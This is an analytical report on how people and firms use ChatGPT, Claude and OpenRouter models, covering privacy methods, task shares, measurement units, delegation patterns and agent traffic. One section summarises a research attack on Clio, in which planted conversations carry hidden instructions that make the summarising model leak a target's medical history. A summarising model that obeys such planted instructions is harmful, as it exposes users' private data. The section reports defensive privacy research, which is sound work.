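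The other drawback is that outsiders can't check the labels. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers from Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluation group METR wrote their own questions for Clio. Each team received results from about 250,000 conversations but never saw the conversations. The teams tested their questions on WildChat, where they could compare the answers with the text. Some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's data. Anthropic removed all the results of one Oxford question because it strongly suspected that the wording had led the model to give wrong answers.

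Anthropic's own researchers can spend weeks revising a question, but repeated privacy reviews made this impractical for the outside teams. Anthropic also reviewed every group description before release and removed or edited between 1.8% and 3.3% of the groups in each study, mainly to avoid publicising ways around its safeguards. Unlike earlier reports, the pilot gave outside teams control over the questions, but they still had to trust Anthropic's labels.

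### Attacks on Clio and stronger guarantees

Clio's privacy protection depends on models following instructions. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, Tamkin and colleagues found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of the summaries, and none of the final group descriptions. They used a model to check for private information, and it had scored 98% on a separate set of difficult examples. An error rate near 2% is too high to measure a 1.5% share precisely, but the drop from 10% is too large to be explained by checking errors.

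That test involved ordinary conversations, whereas *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested what a determined attacker could do. Suppose Clio publishes only groups of at least 50 conversations, and the attacker knows the target's age, gender and one symptom. The attacker plants 49 conversations that resemble the one the target probably had. If the target's conversation joins them, the group is just large enough to publish. The planted text also contains hidden instructions for the summarising model to include the target's details. On a local copy of Clio, with invented medical conversations, the attack revealed the target's medical history in up to 65% of cases, and its answers were almost never wrong.

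Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult to be worthwhile. It announces the dates of a sample only afterwards, and the planted conversations would have to be selected at random from a huge volume of traffic. If Anthropic sampled 1% of conversations, the attacker would need to plant about 4,900 to get 49 into the sample, and the target's conversation would still have only a 1% chance of being included. Privacy researchers at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the pilot's published results and failed, though they linked one group to a popular open-source project. They worked from finished results, so they didn't test whether planting conversations would work.

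Anthropic is probably right that few people face this threat today. But as Annamalai and colleagues point out, the protection depends on the attack being impractical. It could weaken if attackers find easier ways to plant conversations or learn a study's dates in advance.

*Differential privacy* offers a guarantee that doesn't depend on guessing what attackers will do. The idea is to add random noise so that the published results would look nearly the same with or without any one record. Formally, let *M* be the method that produces the results, and let *x* and *x′* be two datasets that differ by one record. For any set of possible results *E*, the method must satisfy

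Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *E*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*M*(*x′*) ∈ *E*] + δ

Smaller values of ε (epsilon) give stronger protection, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for failure. If ε is 1 and δ is negligible, a result that has a 1% chance of appearing without your conversation has at most a 2.7% chance of appearing with it. This holds even if an attacker wrote every other conversation in the dataset, so planting 49 of them wouldn't defeat the protection.

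*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system similar to Clio that meets this standard. The researchers all worked at Google, and one, Peter Kairouz, later co-wrote the attack on Clio. The system finds the centres of the groups with a noisy version of k-means, then adds noise to the size of each group and skips groups that fall below a minimum. For each sampled conversation, a model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list of around 200. The system adds noise to the keyword counts and keeps the most frequent keywords. The model that writes the group's description receives only these keywords, not the conversations or their summaries. The total ε is the sum of the values used for grouping, group sizes and keywords.

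The noise barely affects large groups. With an ε of 0.1 for group sizes, a count would typically be off by about 10, which is a lot for a group of 50 but trivial for a group of 5,000. Reducing conversations to keywords loses more detail. A description based on "marketing", "video" and "small business" doesn't show whether people wanted captions, scripts or advice on cameras, and a new use with no keyword on the list may not show up at all. The noise can also push an empty group over the minimum size, and the system then gives it random keywords and describes a use that doesn't exist. The privacy guarantee applies to a single conversation, so it protects someone who discusses the same illness in 30 conversations much less than someone who mentions it once.

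Differential privacy has smaller drawbacks when the categories are fixed, because the system only has to protect numbers. OpenAI already uses it for Signals, a regularly updated public dataset on individual ChatGPT accounts. *Signals individual data* (2026), updated in October, covers messages from July 2024 to September 2026. OpenAI bases every figure on the same worldwide sample of 100,000 messages a month and warns that detailed breakdowns are less precise. If 400 of those messages came from one US state and 10% of them were about a given topic, sampling error would put the true share between about 7% and 13%, even before OpenAI added any noise.

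## Which tasks people and firms use AI for

Programming makes up about half of the OpenRouter tokens that have a subject label, but technical help of every kind makes up less than 5% of messages on ChatGPT's individual plans. Both figures are probably about right, but they describe different people using different products, and OpenRouter counts tokens while OpenAI counts messages.

### What people ask ChatGPT

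ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users when OpenAI published its study of them in September 2025, which makes it the best place to look for ordinary use. *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, from United Nations University, reports that in June 2025, 29% of messages were requests for practical guidance, 24% for information and 24% for help with writing. Practical guidance covers how-to advice, tutoring, ideas, and questions about health and fitness. Tutoring alone made up about a tenth of all messages, and programming made up 4.2%.

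OpenAI's summary, *How people are using ChatGPT*, also divides messages by what the user wanted. In about 49% of messages, users asked a question or sought advice. In 40%, they told ChatGPT to produce something or carry out a task, and in 11% they did neither, for example reflecting on their day or playing around.

OpenAI has since extended the series with version 3.0 of its Signals dataset, released in October 2026. The company labelled a million messages a month from adults on the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, using the same classifier instructions as in 2025. In *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, Rijo (2026) examined all 24 spreadsheets.

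| Share of messages | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Technical help (programming, maths, data analysis) | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |

Practical guidance has been the largest topic every month since March 2025. In *ChatGPT Data*, Southern (2026) reports that requests for information make up about one in five messages, roughly the same share as writing, and that this share has grown less than earlier data suggested.

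People probably send more requests for technical help than they did in 2024, even though these requests make up a smaller share of messages. *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a news summary of the 2025 study, reports that non-work messages grew about eightfold between June 2024 and July 2025, and work messages more than threefold. The two started out roughly equal, so total messages grew more than fivefold. Even if the total stopped growing after July 2025, a topic whose share fell by two-thirds would have nearly doubled in volume.

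Programmers have also changed tools. OpenAI leaves Codex, its coding agent, out of this dataset, so a programmer who used to paste code into ChatGPT and now gives the whole job to Codex no longer appears in the figures, even though she may be using AI more than before.

ChatGPT's users have changed too. Rijo found that adults under 25 sent 39.3% of messages in July 2024 and 30.6% in September 2026, while users with typically feminine first names went from 42.2% to 51.8%. Some of the shift between topics probably comes from new users with different interests, though the published totals don't show how much.

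### Work and personal use

The 2025 study found that messages unrelated to work rose from 53% of the total in June 2024 to more than 70% a year later. The current figures differ because OpenAI restated earlier months when it enlarged its sample. The new series, reported in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (Rijo, 2026), starts about five points lower, at 48.4% in July 2024, and reaches 67.8% in September 2026. If the restatement lowered the 2025 figures by a similar amount, non-work use had already reached the high 60s by mid-2025 and has hardly changed since.

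The share of messages that are about work depends heavily on the plan. Rijo reports that in September 2026 about three-quarters of messages on the Free plan were unrelated to work, compared with 57.6% on Go, a low-cost paid plan. OpenAI excludes business accounts and warns that its figures probably understate business use as a result. When employees switch to a company ChatGPT account, their work messages no longer count toward the work share.

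Claude's users lean further towards work. Anthropic's March report (Anthropic, 2026) compares a week in February 2026 with its previous sample from November 2025. Personal use of Claude.ai, the consumer chat product, rose from 35% to 42% of conversations, while coursework fell from 19% to 12%, which leaves work at about 46% in both samples. Anthropic attributes part of the coursework decline to winter holidays, and part of the rise in personal use to a wave of more casual users who signed up from around February. Personal use made up 44% of conversations among the newest users, compared with 38% among people who had joined a year earlier.

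In Anthropic's mid-2026 data, personal use made up around 35% of activity in the chat app and Cowork on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. At weekends, people worked on fewer slide decks, asked more medical and investment questions, and sought emotional support more often.

How people appear to use AI at work depends on how their requests are labeled. Writing accounted for 40% of work messages in the 2025 ChatGPT study. *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions* (Rijo, 2026) uses OpenAI's newer figures, which sort work requests by O*NET job activity. Decision-making is the largest category among American users, at 21.6% of work requests. Advice rose from 5.5% to 9.0% in a year, and computer tasks fell to 6.7%. These results are compatible with the earlier one, because a manager's request for a memo comparing two suppliers could reasonably be classified as either writing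 or decision-making. OpenAI's *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026) describes the full release, which covers 165 work activities in nearly 100 countries.

For its mid-2026 report, Anthropic classified conversations by what Claude produced. Work conversations most often ended in a document or report (20%), followed by explanations (9%), email drafts (7%), and analyses or summaries (6%). Personal conversations most often ended in explanations (25%) or recommendations (22%).

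### How far Claude use clusters in a few tasks

Computer and mathematical tasks, most of them programming, are the largest group on Claude. Anthropic's January report (2026) put them at 34% of Claude.ai conversations in November 2025, down from a peak of 40% that March, and at 46% of first-party API records. The most common task in both was modifying software to correct errors, which accounted for 6% of Claude.ai conversations and about a tenth of API records.

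Anthropic's classifier matched Claude.ai conversations in that sample to more than 3,000 work tasks. The ten most common tasks made up 24% of use, compared with the roughly 0.3% they would have made up if use had been spread evenly.

| Sample | Top ten tasks, Claude.ai | Top ten tasks, first-party API |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 21% | – |
| August 2025 | 23% | 28% |
| November 2025 | 24% | 32% |
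| February 2026 | 19% | 33% |

Anthropic says the drop on Claude.ai in February happened because coding moved from the chat app to Claude Code, whose traffic shows up in the API sample, and because people asked more about sports, product comparisons and home maintenance.

The API column is harder to interpret because Claude Code splits a programming job into many small requests, and the classifier labels each one separately. A single bug fix might count as reading documentation, editing code and running tests. This spreads coding over many task categories, so the top-ten share can stay flat while coding takes up more of the traffic. Anthropic believes this is what happened. The top-ten share would probably be higher if Anthropic could count whole jobs.

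Individuals also use AI for more kinds of tasks as they gain experience. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, users had doubled the number of distinct tasks they had tried and were sending 50% more messages a day. OpenAI excluded anyone who sent no messages in the 28 days after creating an account, so people who lost interest immediately don't lower these averages.

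### What firms use AI for

There is less public evidence on firms, and much of it comes from OpenAI. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*, which covers business customers up to June 2026, analyzes more than 10 million messages. Writing was the most common use of ChatGPT. In agent products, coding and "system or agent operations" together made up nearly 75% of messages.

People outside technical teams also use agents for technical work. In design departments, coding made up almost 60% of messages to agents. System or agent operations accounted for about a third of messages in recruiting and about a quarter in sales. The amount of programming people do with AI is therefore a poor guide to how many programmers use it, since it includes work by people in other jobs, such as a designer who builds a working prototype.

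OpenAI has also counted users instead of messages. Its working paper *How Organizations Use AI* found that more than half of active users did some documentation or technical writing in a given week, and nearly half did technical digital work, according to the trade publication TechInformed. These shares overlap because one person can do both. A user count shows how widely a use has spread, but it gives someone who asks one technical question the same weight as someone who asks a hundred, so tasks that many people do only occasionally tend to look bigger than they do in a message count.

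Anthropic's API sample shows what firms build into their own software. Office and administrative tasks, such as managing email, processing documents and scheduling, rose three percentage points to 13% of records between August and November 2025, according to Anthropic's January report. Sales outreach, including finding likely customers and drafting cold emails, at least doubled its share in the three months to February 2026, as did automated trading and market monitoring.

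### Programming and roleplay on OpenRouter

Aubakirova and colleagues report that programming rose from about 11% of OpenRouter's tokens in early 2025 to more than 50% by late in the year. The 11% figure is less reliable because OpenRouter's subject labels are consistent only from May 2025, so it must either rest on older labels or actually describe the spring. The study describes these numbers as shares of tokens in the text but as shares of queries in the chart caption. They are probably shares of tokens, since most of the study measures use that way.

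Zhang and colleagues support the later figure. They used OpenRouter data up to October 2026, which sort requests into twelve categories, and found that programming accounted for half of the classified tokens and technology for another fifth. OpenRouter handled far more traffic in 2026 than in 2025, so programming's share seems to have stayed near half instead of continuing to climb.

The mix of tasks differs widely between model developers. In 2025 programming and technology made up more than 80% of Claude's tokens. Google's models had a much broader mix, with programming at about 18% by the end of the year. For the Chinese developer DeepSeek, roleplay and casual chat often exceeded two-thirds. Some of the category names are misleading. About 80% of "science" tokens concerned machine learning and AI rather than fields such as physics or biology. Science also fell from more than half of OpenAI's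 tokens to under 15% within 2025. A drop that large seems more likely to reflect a few big customers coming and going, or a change in labelling, than a change in what people wanted.

Roleplay was the largest use of open-weight models, at about 52% of their tokens, while programming made up 15% to 20%. Open-weight models accounted for roughly a third of all OpenRouter tokens by late 2025, so roleplay on these models alone would have been about a sixth of the total. Nearly 60% of roleplay tokens carried Google's label for roleplaying games, and the labels for writers' resources and adult content each covered about 15%.

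Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that people choose open-weight models for roleplay because the models are easier to customise and often have weaker content filters. This is consistent with the small amount of roleplay seen elsewhere. OpenAI describes self-expression as a niche use of ChatGPT, and the nearest equivalent on Claude is personal creative writing, mostly fan fiction, invented worlds and poetry. Roleplay users also seem to stay with a model longer than programmers do. Zhang and colleagues found that a leading model loses half its share of programming tokens in about nine weeks, but takes seven months to lose half its share of roleplay.

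### How much of the disagreement comes from the unit

The table gives each source's figure for programming or the closest category to it.

| Traffic | Period | Unit | Programming or nearest category |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter | To October 2026 | Tokens | About 50%, plus 20% technology |
| Claude first-party API | November 2025 | Records | 46% |
| Claude.ai | February 2026 | Conversations | 35% |
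| Claude chat and Cowork | Mid-2026 | Conversations | About a sixth produce code or other technical work |
| ChatGPT, individual plans | September 2026 | Messages | 4.6% |
| OpenAI agents at firms | June 2026 | Messages | Nearly 75%, including system operations |

A hypothetical company that handles 1,000 user instructions in a day shows the effect of the choice of unit alone. Of these instructions, 950 come from people seeking advice, and each takes one request with a 1,000-token prompt. The other 50 come from programmers telling an agent to fix a bug. Each fix takes 20 requests and 580,000 prompt tokens, as in the earlier coding agent example.

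| Unit | Advice | Programming | Programming's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| User messages | 950 | 50 | 5% |
| Requests to the model | 950 | 1,000 | 51% |
| Prompt tokens | 950,000 | 29 million | 97% |

The same day's traffic is 95% advice by messages and 97% programming by tokens.

It is possible to estimate part of the real effect on OpenRouter. Suppose programming has a share *s* of tokens, and its requests are *r* times as long as the others. Its share of requests is then

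*s* / (*s* + *r*(1 − *s*))

Aubakirova and colleagues found that programming prompts were three to four times as long as general ones. Programming accounted for half of the tokens, so it would make up only 20% to 25% of requests. An agent also makes many requests for each instruction. If programming took five requests per instruction and everything else took one, programming would make up 5% or 6% of instructions, close to the share of technical help on ChatGPT. The figure of five is invented, so the match is a coincidence, but counting tokens instead of instructions could plausibly produce a gap of this size by itself.

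Anthropic's mid-2026 data show the same effect within a chat product. Among work conversations, building an app used more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, while a typical explanation used about a fifth of the median. Building an app therefore used at least 15 times as many tokens as an explanation. If people asked for ten explanations for every app, the apps would still use 60% of the combined tokens.

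Codex accounted for 64% of the output tokens that OpenAI's business customers generated with Codex and ChatGPT in June 2026. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) notes that this share reflects both how often people use Codex and how much it writes each time. Output tokens exclude the text an agent rereads at every step, so Codex's share of all tokens is probably higher.

### How much comes from the users and the product

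The unit of counting can't explain all the differences, because large gaps remain between sources that count in similar ways. About a sixth of conversations in Claude's chat app and Cowork produce code or other technical work, nearly four times the share of technical help on ChatGPT. OpenAI counts messages and Anthropic counts conversations, which probably makes the gap look smaller than it is, because conversations about code are likely to run longer than average and so would make up a larger share of messages. The categories don't match exactly, but ChatGPT's includes maths and data analysis, so a narrower definition would only lower its figure. So Claude seems to attract more people who write software.

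Claude's own figures differ mostly because some label conversations by task and others by output. In mid-2026, roughly 30% of Claude use still matched computer and mathematical tasks, about twice the share of conversations that produced code. For example, when a programmer asks why a test keeps failing and gets a two-paragraph answer, the task is labeled as computer work and the output as an explanation.

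What people use AI for depends partly on the product, even when the users are the same. OpenAI's business customers use ChatGPT mostly for writing and the company's agents mostly for coding, and many of them have both. Anthropic found a smaller difference among researchers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* reports that Anthropic examined 207,049 research sessions for a study it published in November 2026. The researchers were analysing data in 33.7% of their Claude sessions but in 48.1% of those in Claude Code.

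Programming's 50% share on OpenRouter is about eleven times its 4.6% share on ChatGPT. The length of programming requests accounts for a factor of a little over two, which leaves a factor of about five. Part of this remainder also comes from the difference in units, because agents make several requests per instruction. The rest comes from differences in users, products and labels. The published figures don't allow a finer split.

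### Coding tool or everyday adviser

The case for AI as a coding tool is strongest when use is measured by computing and spending. Software work accounts for more of both on OpenRouter than any other use. Aubakirova and colleagues found that programming tokens cost close to the median for all subjects, $0.73 per million, while technology tokens cost far more than any other kind. Roleplay, the main competitor by volume, was cheap. Software's share of spending is therefore probably at least as large as its share of tokens. Data on Claude's API traffic and on agents at OpenAI's business customers also support the case, although Anthropic counts records and OpenAI counts messages.

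This evidence comes mostly from people who build software or buy agents. Many of the tokens also repeat earlier text, so software's share of tokens overstates its share of the distinct text that models process. None of these sources supports the claim that most people use AI for coding.

The claim that AI is used mostly to understand or decide things is best supported for people using chatbots. The HBS AI Institute's *Here's What People Actually Do With ChatGPT* contrasts headlines about coding tools with OpenAI's findings, and newer data still support the claim. Practical guidance and information together make up about half of messages on ChatGPT's individual plans. Explanations are Claude's most common output in chat and Cowork, at 17% of conversations. Even at work, Americans on individual plans use ChatGPT for decisions more than for any other activity.

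"Mainly" overstates the case here too. In 2025, four in ten ChatGPT messages told it to do something, and writing still accounts for about a fifth of messages today. OpenAI also excluded Codex and all business accounts from its count, which removed much of the competing usage. And counting messages gives a question about dinner the same weight as an instruction that takes an agent all afternoon to carry out.

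## Whether users delegate work or do it with the model

Anthropic labels conversations by how the user and the model divide the work, as well as by task. A list of tasks would put under writing both a user who asks Claude to write a report and one who spends an hour improving a draft with it. The classifier looks for five patterns, which Anthropic sorts into *automation*, where the user hands over a task, and *augmentation*, where the user and the model work on it together.

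| Pattern | Group | What the user does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | Automation | Hands over a task with little back-and-forth | "Translate this document" |
| Feedback loop | Automation | Hands over a task and sends corrections as needed | Asks for an edited email, then for a more casual one |
| Task iteration | Augmentation | Works through a task with Claude | Drafts a speech with Claude, rewriting parts between turns |
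| Learning | Augmentation | Asks for information or an explanation | Asks how a mortgage works |
| Validation | Augmentation | Asks for feedback on their own work | Pastes in a cover letter and asks what is weak |

The first two examples are Anthropic's own. A few percent of Claude.ai conversations fit none of the patterns.

The group names describe some of their patterns only loosely. "Augmentation" includes plain questions, so someone who looks up how mortgages work counts as collaborating with Claude, while "automation" includes feedback loops, in which a person reads each version and asks for changes. Feedback loops are also hard to distinguish from task iteration, and two careful readers could easily disagree about how to classify the email.

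### How the split has moved

*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) contains the first figures for API customers. In August 2025, 77% of API records showed automation and 12% showed augmentation, while Claude.ai use was split almost evenly between the two. The February 2026 figures for Claude.ai below come from *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (businessdatasolutions, 2026), a summary of Anthropic's March report.

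| Data from | Claude.ai automation | Claude.ai augmentation | Directive only, Claude.ai | First-party API automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 41% | 56% | 27% | – |
| August 2025 | 49% | 47% | 39% | 77% |
| November 2025 | 45% | 52% | 32% | About 75% |
| February 2026 | 44% | 53% | – | Fell sharply |

The series has no obvious continuation in Anthropic's June 2026 report. Anthropic changed its sampling for that report and combined the chat app with Cowork, and the main text gives no overall split for either chat or the API.

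When the share of directive conversations jumped in 2025, Appel and colleagues suggested that better models needed fewer corrections, or that people had grown more confident about handing over whole tasks. Three months later the share fell, and Anthropic suggested in its January report that new features such as file creation and memory had drawn users into more collaborative work.

A change of classifier might also explain the fall in automation between August and November. Appel and colleagues labelled the August conversations with two versions of Claude, and the automation share was 49% with the newer version and 45% with the older one. For November, Anthropic switched to a third version, which also gave 45%. The fall is therefore no bigger than the difference between two classifiers applied to the same conversations. Anthropic fairly calls such effects modest, but the changes it is trying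 to measure are also small.

Some of the movement was probably real. Directive conversations fell by seven percentage points, while feedback loops rose from about 10% to 13%, so some users may have kept handing over tasks but followed up more often. Claude.ai stayed within a few points of an even split from August 2025 to February 2026. The data don't support a stronger claim about a trend.

### The sharp fall on the API

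According to Anthropic's March report, API automation "decreased sharply" between November 2025 and February 2026. The main text gives no cause, and the size of the fall appears only in an appendix chart. The trade publication PPC Land, in *experienced claude users succeed 10 more and the gap is widening*, attributes the fall to a shift in how workflows are classified. However, the March report uses the same five patterns and two groups as before and announces no change to them.

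Claude Code's small requests, each labelled separately, had grown into a large share of the API sample. Each record is a single prompt and response, sometimes from the middle of a session. A record from halfway through a bug fix might contain a test result and Claude's next step. That record doesn't show the programmer delegating a task, even if they delegated the entire job ten minutes earlier.

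Augmentation on the API rose only "slightly", according to the March report. If automation fell a lot over the same period, the share of records that match no pattern, already 11% in August 2025, must have grown. That is consistent with this explanation, because a large increase in fragments would raise that share.

The same report says coding is moving from the chat app to "more automated workflows" on the API. That shift would be odd if businesses were also delegating less to Claude. The fall is more likely to come from the mix of records than from a change in how much people delegate, though Anthropic hasn't confirmed this.

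### Whether "automated" means that no person is involved

Appel and colleagues write that when businesses build Claude into their software, the output "flows directly to end users or downstream systems." That is surely true of many systems, but the API sample can't show how many because each record ends with Claude's response.

The label shows only that, in the recorded exchange, the user wanted a finished result and gave little or no further direction. It does not show whether anyone checked the result.

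| | Someone checks the result | Nobody checks the result |
|---|---|---|
| **Automation** | A lawyer has Claude summarise a contract, then compares the summary with the original | A shop's software sends Claude's replies straight to customers |
| **Augmentation** | An analyst refines a forecast with Claude and tests the final version | A student revises an essay over ten turns and hands in the last version unread |

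Anthropic's figures show how much use is automated but not how often people check the results, which is what matters to people who worry about oversight. Suppose 77 of 100 API records are automated. If people check 90% of those results, about 8 go unchecked, and if they check 10%, about 69 do. The published number is consistent with both possibilities.

To tell whether users delegate work or do it with the model, researchers would have to observe what happens after the response. They would need to know whether anyone opened it or changed it before using it, whether the software waited for approval before acting, and how often the person approving it caught a mistake. Customers' code-review or help-desk records could show some of this, but the company that sells the model doesn't have them.

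Wilmers and colleagues report that by August 2026, interactive agents at Anthropic were working six times as many hours as employees. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Many have instead built tools that show what the agents are doing. But the agents still rely on human input, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that waiting for it causes 80% of delays in Claude sessions at Anthropic.

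These findings are compatible because an employee can answer an agent's question without reading most of what the agent wrote. Labeling such a session simply "automated" or "augmented" would obscure this. Anthropic is an extreme case, so other firms may have far less output to check, or far fewer people who know how to check it.

Interviews can capture some of what transcripts leave out, such as who reviews the output, although people may overstate how carefully they check it. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, and discusses top-down automation separately from bottom-up experimentation by staff.

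### Autonomy

Automation also differs from *autonomy*, which Anthropic defines as how much decision-making the user leaves to Claude. A request to translate a paragraph into French is highly automated because the user wants only the finished translation, but it leaves Claude few decisions. A request to design a website leaves it many. Claude rates the autonomy in each conversation from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme).

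In November 2025, API use showed lower autonomy than Claude.ai use at every level of task complexity, even though far more of it was automated. Businesses seemed to be giving Claude many small, tightly specified jobs. The API's scores may also have been lower because some records captured only a single step of a project, which leaves less to decide than the whole project. On Claude.ai, average autonomy rose from 3.38 to 3.41 by February, a change that can be statistically significant in a sample of a million conversations but has little practical meaning.

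In the June report, average autonomy was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork, and it was higher for 26 of the 31 kinds of output Anthropic compared. About a third of the gap arose because people make different things in Claude Code, and the rest because they delegate more when making the same thing. For example, a blog post typically took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork but a single human prompt in Claude Code.

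Among sessions that ran on Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-range model, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher, so the difference isn't fully explained by Claude Code users choosing stronger models more often. The product seems to matter more than the model, though people who want to delegate presumably also pick the product that makes it easy.

Autonomy ratings are rough. Anthropic checked its new measures against a researcher's judgement on a small set of transcripts and claims only that they point in the right direction. The ratings also describe how much room an instruction leaves Claude, so they can miss how closely the user checks the work. A programmer who gives Claude Code one prompt may still read every line it writes.

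### Task success

*Task success* is Claude's own assessment of whether it completed the task. In November 2025, Claude judged 67% of Claude.ai conversations successful but only 49% of API records. Anthropic suggests that the rate is higher in chat because users can clarify what they want and correct mistakes over several turns. Sampling could also explain part of the gap, because a record from the middle of a job shows unfinished work, which the classifier may mark as a failure even if the job later succeeds.

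The success rate on the API fell from about 60% for tasks that would take a person less than an hour to roughly 45% for tasks of five hours or more. It fell much more slowly on Claude.ai. Neither result isolates the model's ability, because people choose which tasks to bring and may avoid those they expect the model to fail. The data also predate Claude Opus 4.5, and models have improved a great deal since then.

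The assessment stops where the transcript stops. Code that looks finished may break the next morning, and Claude would have recorded a success.

### How the move of coding affects the figures

Anthropic reports that the share of API use for computer and mathematical tasks grew by 14% between August 2025 and February 2026, while their share of Claude.ai use fell by 18%. These changes are proportional, so a 44% share that grows by 14% becomes about 50%.

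The published levels for Claude.ai went only from 36% in August to 35% in February, while the 18% decline would have left about 30%. According to a footnote in Anthropic's March report, the February figure uses a newer version of the government's occupation codes, so it isn't directly comparable with the earlier ones. This probably explains the discrepancy.

Moving coding out of Claude.ai can change the app's automation share even if nobody changes how they work. Suppose 450 of 1,000 Claude.ai conversations are automated, or 45%, and 100 coding conversations then move to Claude Code. If users had delegated all 100, 350 of the remaining 900 would be automated, or 39%. If they had instead worked through all 100 with Claude, the share would be 450 of 900, or 50%. Anthropic describes the coding that left as augmentative, which would push the share up.

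The Claude.ai split therefore measures only what people still do in a chat window. A job that moves to Claude Code may involve much more delegation than before, and it reappears in the API sample as dozens of fragments that don't fit the five patterns well. The Decoder noted that in the January data the automation label relates only loosely to work by agents, which Anthropic's figures didn't track separately. By June 2026, Anthropic had acknowledged that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI.

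### Whether experience improves results

In the March report, Anthropic compared people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with everyone else. The table gives the figures that businessdatasolutions took from the full report.

| Share of conversations | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | 38.1% | 29.4% |
| Feedback loop | 11.7% | 12.1% |
| Task iteration | 24.5% | 28.2% |
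| Learning | 21.3% | 24.7% |
| Validation | 4.4% | 5.6% |
| Judged successful by Claude | 66.7% | 73.1% |

Experienced users delegate less, at least in the chat app. This counts against an idea Anthropic had considered a year earlier, that people delegate more as they learn to trust the model. Similarly, Appel and colleagues found that people in countries with higher Claude use also use it more collaboratively, even after accounting for differences in their tasks. But experienced users may also be the ones who have moved their largest delegated jobs to Claude Code, where those jobs would no longer count as chat conversations.

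The 10% difference in success that Anthropic reports is relative, since 73.1% is about a tenth higher than 66.7%. Anthropic then tested whether experienced users simply bring easier work. In the basic comparison, experienced users had a success rate about 5 percentage points higher. When Anthropic compared users within the same narrow task, such as financial analysis of a specific company, the gap shrank to about 3 points. It was about 4 points when Anthropic also controlled for the model, the country and whether the use was for work, coursework or personal reasons. The result was similar under other definitions of an experienced user.

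These controls make it unlikely that task choice explains everything, but they don't show that people improve with practice. Early users may have been more technical from the start, and the February sample overlapped with a Super Bowl advertising campaign that brought in many first-time users.

People who get poor results may also give up. Suppose half of new users succeed in 80% of their conversations and the other half in 60%, for an average of 70%. Six months later, all of the more successful group remain, but half of the less successful group have left. If those who remain use Claude equally often, the average is now 73.3%, even though nobody has improved. That 3.3-point increase is about as large as the gap Anthropic found after its controls, and comparing people within the same task wouldn't remove it.

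Following the same people from their first week would solve much of this problem. Wilmers and colleagues did something similar with Anthropic's employees and found that a given person's output rose as they adopted new AI tools. But output isn't the same as success in a conversation, and the models were improving over the same months, so the gain can't be attributed to practice alone.

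## How much of the traffic comes from AI agents

People delegate most when they hand a job to an agent, but usage records have no field that reliably marks agent work. Researchers have to infer it from indirect signs, and their estimates of agents' share of AI use depend heavily on which sign they choose.

### What counts as agentic use

OpenRouter records which requests get a response that ends in a tool call. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, a November 2026 paper by Borri, Cheremukhin, Liu and Tsyvinski, counts all the tokens in such a request as agentic. The *agentic share* is the percentage of all tokens that are agentic.

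The test is easy to apply, but it makes mistakes in both directions. If someone asks a chatbot about tomorrow's weather, the app might send the model a 1,000-token prompt, the model might request a web search, and the app would then send everything back with 4,000 tokens of search results. Only the first request counts as agentic, so about a sixth of the tokens count as agent traffic, although few people would call this an agent. Programmers also use tool calls to get answers in a fixed format, such as when extracting names and dates from invoices. Those requests count as agentic too, even if the software only stores the answer.

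The test doesn't count the last step of a real agent, however. In the earlier bug-fixing example, the last of the 20 calls ends in ordinary text that tells the programmer what was wrong, and it accounts for 48,000 of the 580,000 prompt tokens. A marketplace that carried only such agents would therefore have an agentic share of about 92%. The test also misses some coding agents completely, because they have the model write its commands as ordinary text, which the agent's software then picks out.

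Since September 2025 OpenRouter has also recorded whether the software offered the model any tools. Aubakirova and colleagues left this measure out of their study because it was so new, but they note that it must give higher figures than counting tool calls, since a model can only call tools it has been offered. The measure captures an agent's last step, when the model answers without calling a tool, but it would also count a "thanks" typed into a chat app that offers a search tool with every message.

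A classifier can also label the task. OpenRouter's newest classifier groups workflow execution, multi-step planning and web search under agent work. It puts debugging in a separate coding group, even when an agent does it. The weather question could therefore count as agent work while the 20-step bug fix does not.

Researchers can also measure how long a model works without human input. This measure comes closest to what most people mean by an autonomous agent, but it requires a record of the whole session, and a slow model will look more autonomous than a fast one.

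| Sign of agentic use | Wrongly counts | Wrongly leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Response ends in a tool call | A chatbot's single web search | An agent's final report |
| Software offered tools | "Thanks" in an app that always offers search | Agents that write commands as ordinary text |
| Classifier labels the task as agent work | A one-message request for a plan | A coding agent's bug fix |
| Long run without human input | A simple task on a slow model | An agent that finishes in 30 seconds |

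Some studies avoid the problem by treating a whole product as agentic. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) does this with OpenAI's Codex and also checks how well the approach works. In the week before 11 June 2026, 60.3% of Codex turns (a turn is one user message and everything the model does in response) used at least one external tool, compared with 21.9% of ChatGPT turns, so the product is an imperfect guide to whether a turn involves tools.

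### How the agentic share rose on OpenRouter

*The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* has the longest public series on agents. The table gives selected months, in trillions of tokens.

| Month | All tokens | Agentic tokens | Other tokens | Agentic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
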